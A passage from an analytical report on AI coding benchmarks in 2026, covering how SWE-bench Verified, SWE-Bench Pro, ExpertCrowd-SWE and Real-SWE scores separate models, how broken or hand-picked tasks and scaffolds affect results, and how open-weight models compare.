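Altered code can stay fully open, since a benchmark's builders can publish their method and generate a new version for each test. Altering the code makes the test less realistic, though. Renaming `QuerySet` makes an old patch harder to recall, but it also keeps the model from using what it has learned from Django's manuals and public discussion, which a programmer working on Django would expect it to use.

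## Which differences between models the scores show

A benchmark with perfect tests and no leaked answers could still fail to show which of two models is better. A task separates two models only if one solves it and the other doesn't. If *s* of *n* models solve a task, it separates *s*(*n* − *s*) pairs of them. Among the 45 pairs that ten models form, a task that five models solve separates 25, one that nine solve separates 9, and one that all ten solve separates none.

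A task helps to rank systems only if some solve it and others fail, and task-by-task result tables show which tasks do this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* has a row for each of 82 systems, most of them a model paired with a scaffold, and a column for each of 2,078 tasks in eight languages. No system solved the task of fixing wrong indentation in code converted for a new version of Svelte, a web framework. Another task was to fix a mathematics library that ignored the third coordinate when it measured the distance between two points, and 60% of the systems that tried it succeeded.

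The averages in such a table can mislead because only a third of its cells are filled. One system using GPT-5.2 averages 39%, below several that use the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most likely because the systems attempted different tasks.

Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses a similar table to judge saturation by how many tasks at least one agent has solved. This can make a benchmark look more saturated than it is, since one lucky run among dozens of agents is enough for a task to count as solved.

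### How broken tasks lower the ceiling

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks scores 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, and one that solves 99% of them scores 89.1%. The impossible tasks narrow the gap between the models only slightly, from 4 points to 3.6, but they make the benchmark look further from saturation than it is. The better model appears to have 11 points left to gain when it has less than one. The weaker model fails five times as many sound tasks as the better one, but only a third more tasks overall.

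Broken tasks are hard to correct for because models sometimes pass them. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best model now fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Near the top of the ranking, a model's lead may come from guessing or remembering details that the task didn't state.

### Two benchmarks that filled up

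The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 80.9% in February 2026. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%, according to the archived *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models.

Claude Opus 5 solved four more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is too small a lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Even in the most favourable case, where Claude solved four tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed and their results matched on all the others, two equally good models would split four such tasks that unevenly one time in eight. By the same reasoning, no single-run lead of fewer than six tasks, or 1.2 points on this benchmark, can be significant.

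The quickest tasks were the first on which scores stopped distinguishing between models. The table uses time estimates that OpenAI's developers made in 2024 and leaves out the three tasks rated above four hours.

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 76.4% |
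| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 81% | 50% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score almost the same on the quickest tasks but differ by 24 points on tasks that take one to four hours. There are so few of these long tasks that the gap adds only about two points to the difference in the models' overall scores.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro approached the maximum faster. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's July 2026 audit. Better models explain only part of the rise. GPT-5 scored the initial 23.3% in 2025, and Scale AI's leaderboard now lists the same model at 41.8%. Some of Scale AI's runs had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while others had no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns, so looser limits probably explain much of GPT-5's increase.

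The best score on the original public tasks on Scale AI's leaderboard is now 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Morph, which sells access to coding models, has summarised companies' own results on these tasks, and the best of these is 89.9%, by Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The two figures can both be correct because Scale AI hasn't listed Claude Opus 5.5 and the companies use their own scaffolds.

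The top three systems on the repaired version of the benchmark score within 0.3 points of one another, a difference of about two tasks, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. Scale AI also selected a hard subset of 51 tasks, but Claude Opus 5 solves 50 of them (98.0%) and the next two systems solve 47 each (92.2%).

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

Benchmark builders can restore the differences between models' scores by writing harder tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, published in November 2026 by Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers, has 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. Seventeen engineers wrote the tasks for projects they knew well. The typical request is 148 words, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines in four or five files. Toptal has released 24 of the tasks and keeps the rest private.

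Task writers were told to make tasks hard by requiring reasoning, never by withholding information. A task could require the agent to combine several parts of the code or notice an unstated project convention. Writers could not make a task depend on facts that appear nowhere in the repository, or require a particular implementation without saying so.

Each task has a list of weighted criteria, typically ten, most of them automatic tests of behaviour. The weights add up to 1, and a patch earns the total weight of the criteria it meets. Some criteria are blockers. If a patch fails one, its score is

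min(Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, *κ*)

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, *cᵢ* is how far the patch meets it (from 0 to 1), and *κ* is a cap such as 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have gates, conditions that reduce the score to zero if the patch breaks them. Suppose a `slugify` patch met criteria worth 0.9 but failed a blocker with a cap of 0.60. It would score 0.60, where FrontierCode would give it nothing. If it had also edited the project's existing tests and a gate forbade this, it would score zero.

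Before accepting a task, the builders checked that the reference solution scored exactly 1 and that both the untouched code and a patch that only changed a comment scored 0. For 35 tasks, they also checked that the grader accepted a different valid solution, and for 30, that it rejected a cheating patch, such as one that handled only the tested inputs.

Seven models attempted every task five times in October 2026, without internet access and with up to 1,000 steps per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no valid run on one task. The margins in the table show how much the scores might change on a different sample of similar tasks.

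| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
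| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

A score of 67.3% here includes partial credit, so it is not equivalent to a resolved rate of 67.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in only about a quarter of its runs. Under pass-or-fail grading, the bottom four models would all have scored between 1% and 4%, so most of the difference between their scores comes from partial credit.

The researchers tested the gaps by comparing models task by task:

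| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% interval | Tasks on which the first model did better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 | −1.4 to 9.7 | 53 / 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.2 | 11.8 to 22.1 | 70 / 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.5 | 1.6 to 10.5 | 63 / 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.5 | 3.0 to 11.0 | 50 / 43 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.0 | −2.2 to 3.5 | 64 / 32 |
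| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 | 0.3 | −3.4 to 3.8 | 45 / 49 |

A gap between two models is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero. The top two models don't differ significantly, nor do the bottom three, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each differ significantly from every other model. The gap between those two is the least certain of the significant ones, because its interval comes close to zero and the researchers didn't widen it to account for multiple comparisons. Qwen 3.8 Max did better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on twice as many tasks as it did worse, but their averages are nearly equal, so DeepSeek must have won by larger margins.

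The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are tied, but their scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on eight of these and GPT-6 Astra on six. Claude Opus 5.5 also earned full credit at least once on more tasks, which suits someone who can check several attempts. GPT-6 Astra is better suited to someone who wants to rely on a single attempt, because it earned full credit on all five attempts on more tasks.

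Rerunning attempts that hit the limit on steps or output may have helped Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers discarded and reran every such attempt, 27 for Claude and 55 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and report none for GPT-6 Astra. If Claude's 27 discarded attempts had been on typical tasks and had scored zero, its score would have been about 3.6 points lower, enough to erase its lead. Unfinished work could still have earned partial credit, so the true effect is probably smaller.

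### What choosing hard tasks does to the scores

Toptal selected the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models. Selecting tasks this way can lower scores and widen the gap between models. Suppose engineers had written 300 tasks, of which one model solved 260 (87%) and another 240 (80%). If the builders removed 200 tasks that both models had solved, the first would score 60% on the remaining 100 and the second 40%, so the gap would grow from 7 points to 20.

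Selecting tasks this way is sensible for a test meant to separate models, but it means the scores don't estimate how often a model would succeed on ordinary requests from experts. The selection also partly explains why there were 80 tasks on which no model earned full credit in all five runs.

Selecting tasks that one model failed can be unfair to that model. Some of the failures will be due to bad luck or the model's particular weaknesses, and a rival without those weaknesses will look better than it is. The task authors tried their tasks on Claude Opus 5, which isn't among the seven models. If Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 share its weaknesses, the selection may have lowered their scores somewhat.

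The two leaders scored about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on DeepSWE, another benchmark with newly written tasks. All four were between 71.4% and 72.3% in early October, but they span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is third on DeepSWE and sixth of seven on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The ExpertCrowd-SWE team suggests that its task design and partial credit reveal differences that DeepSWE misses. Its selection of hard tasks probably contributes too. The tools may also matter, since Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model the kind of tools its maker provides. Together, the two results are good evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are close, but they don't settle where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks.

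### Ten tasks on private code

ExpertCrowd-SWE's projects are nearly all public, so models have probably seen much of the code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) instead uses private code licensed from companies, including the code for an events app with more than 200,000 users. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. To fix it, the agent has to apply each business's tax method, leave exempt customers untaxed, use the right account with an outside tax service and keep issuing invoices when that service rejects an address.

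Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and scaffold in September 2026, with eight runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol was last with 16.2%.

With only ten tasks, a task that a model always solves adds ten points to its score, so two or three tasks could account for the whole gap between first and last place. Claude Fable 5.1's 38.8% comes from 31 successes in 80 runs. If the runs were independent, its standard error would be about 5 points. If the model either always solved a task or never did, repeating each task eight times would add no information, and the standard error would be about 15 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, so Claude's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, a difference of four runs, is weak evidence that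 it is the better model. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, which has ten times as many tasks, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 17 points.

Ten tasks are enough to show that the best agents still fail at some real company work most of the time, but too few to rank agents or establish a typical success rate on private code.

SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set is a better guide because it has 276 tasks. According to Morph, Muse Spark 1.1 leads on this set with 51.5%, ten points below its score on the public set. GPT-5.4 ranks second on the public set but fourth on the commercial set, with 43.4%. The order of the top four is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about six points. The ranking also includes none of the newest models.

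### How much comes from the scaffold

A common scaffold removes one difference between entries, and the SWE-bench team says that it doesn't tune its Bash Only set-up to raise scores. Vals AI used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, for nearly all of its 88 entries, but also ran two models in others:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
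| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex), 76.2% (Factory) |

Changing the scaffold for GPT-5.5 made as much difference to the score as switching to Claude Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. The models did better in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, than in the companies' own products, Claude Code and Codex, perhaps because they worked longer in it. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 per task in mini-SWE-agent and $0.67 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much in mini-SWE-agent as in Codex. The comparison may therefore partly measure how much work each scaffold allowed or encouraged.

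GitHub controlled for more of this when it compared its Copilot CLI with Claude Code and Codex CLI. It ran four models on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, with medium reasoning effort and the same amount of context throughout. Copilot sometimes did slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, and GitHub judged all the differences to be within normal variation between runs. GitHub sells Copilot, but it claims only that the scaffolds are about equal. Variation between runs can reach several points, so the result doesn't rule out small differences between the scaffolds.

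Morph reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which a team at the research institute imec ran two open models on 64 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with three scaffolds. One model solved 28 to 33 tasks depending on the scaffold, and the other solved 32 or 33. With the second model, however, the Claude Code scaffold used twice as much computing time as Codex.

Scaffolds seem to have mattered more for older models. In Stanford AIMS Lab's table, OpenAI's o3-mini averages 49% with Agentless and 26% with OpenHands, an agent scaffold, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 46% and 57%. Which model scores higher depends on the scaffold, though the systems may not have attempted exactly the same tasks. o3-mini may have been poor at using tools over many steps, which Agentless doesn't require.

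For recent models with ample budgets, choosing one good scaffold over another changes a SWE-bench Verified score by an estimated zero to six points. Tight limits can lower scores far more, as GPT-5's two scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026.

### Reasoning effort and number of steps

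The effect of reasoning effort is harder to estimate because these comparisons don't vary it alone. GitHub held it at medium, while the ExpertCrowd-SWE team used each model's high-effort default and left other settings to future work. A rough comparison is possible for GPT-5, which scores 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified at medium effort in a University of Wisconsin–Madison guide to SWE-bench and 69.0% at Vals AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 70.6% in the guide and 70.0% at Vals AI. Effort might explain GPT-5's four-point difference, but so might chance or a different version of the scaffold. DeepSWE's results would allow a cleaner estimate because they include a separate entry for each effort setting in the same scaffold.

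More steps don't necessarily mean a better result. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, yet their scores are statistically tied. Models differ in how much they do in a single step, but even within each model, longer runs scored about the same as shorter ones. Extra steps may still help, because agents probably take more of them on harder tasks, where they would otherwise do worse.

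### Open-weight and closed models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. On SWE-bench Verified, these models have almost caught up with closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from an open-weight family, scores 0.6 points below Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI paid $0.10 per task to run it, compared with $1.29 for Claude. But most models near the top of a saturated benchmark get similar scores.

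In a table from July 2026, the gap between models varied widely with the benchmark. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, compared the same models on SWE-bench Multilingual and on FrontierCode, which also grades whether a patch could be merged. The open-weight GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 2.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual (74.5% against 76.8%) but by 18.5 points on FrontierCode. Cognition's own SWE-1.7, trained further from the open-weight Kimi K2.7, came within a point of GPT-5.5 on both. Much of the gap on FrontierCode may therefore come from later training, although Cognition built that benchmark and may have trained its model for similar work.

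The gap between the strongest models and open-weight models looks widest on long projects. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had nine models build 17 web products through a total of 241 feature requests. A build counts as fully working only if it passes all its test plans. None of the three strongest models met this standard in more than 65% of its builds, and the open-weight models never met it.

That contrast may overstate the difference, because the rule is strict. Each product has 32 test plans on average. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would complete about half of its builds, and one that passed 90% would complete about 3%. An open-weight model could therefore pass most of its test plans and still score zero.

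Size and price also complicate the comparison between open-weight and closed models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored less than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but DeepSeek's Flash models are its smaller, cheaper ones. On Real-SWE, the open-weight GLM 5.3 came fourth of eight with 28.8%, ahead of closed models from Meta, xAI and OpenAI, though ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. The evidence supports a small gap on short bug fixes and probably a larger one on long or demanding work, but it doesn't show how much of either gap is due to openness itself.

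### The same models on replace and patch tasks

Few current models have scores in both formats. The closest comparison is between SWE-bench Verified and the CoreCodeBench tasks that require writing a missing block of code from a description. Several models from late 2025 have scores on both. On Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both score 76.4% and GPT-5.2 scores 75.8%, a difference of three tasks. On the writing tasks, GPT-5.2 scores about ten points lower than the other two. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 8 points lower than GPT-5.2 on Verified but slightly higher on the writing tasks, though that lead is small enough to be chance.

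The difference may come from how the models were run as much as from the task format. On Verified, the models worked as agents and could test their code, while on CoreCodeBench they had to give a single answer. GPT-5.2 may depend more than the others on running and correcting its code. A fair comparison would give the same agent both kinds of task from the same repositories, with the same budget.

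Even this rough comparison isn't available for the leading models of late 2026, because REPOCOD's leaderboard stops at models from 2024 and Breakpoint's published results cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Current scores therefore provide a good deal of evidence about which models are better at producing patches, but very little about which are better at replacing function bodies.
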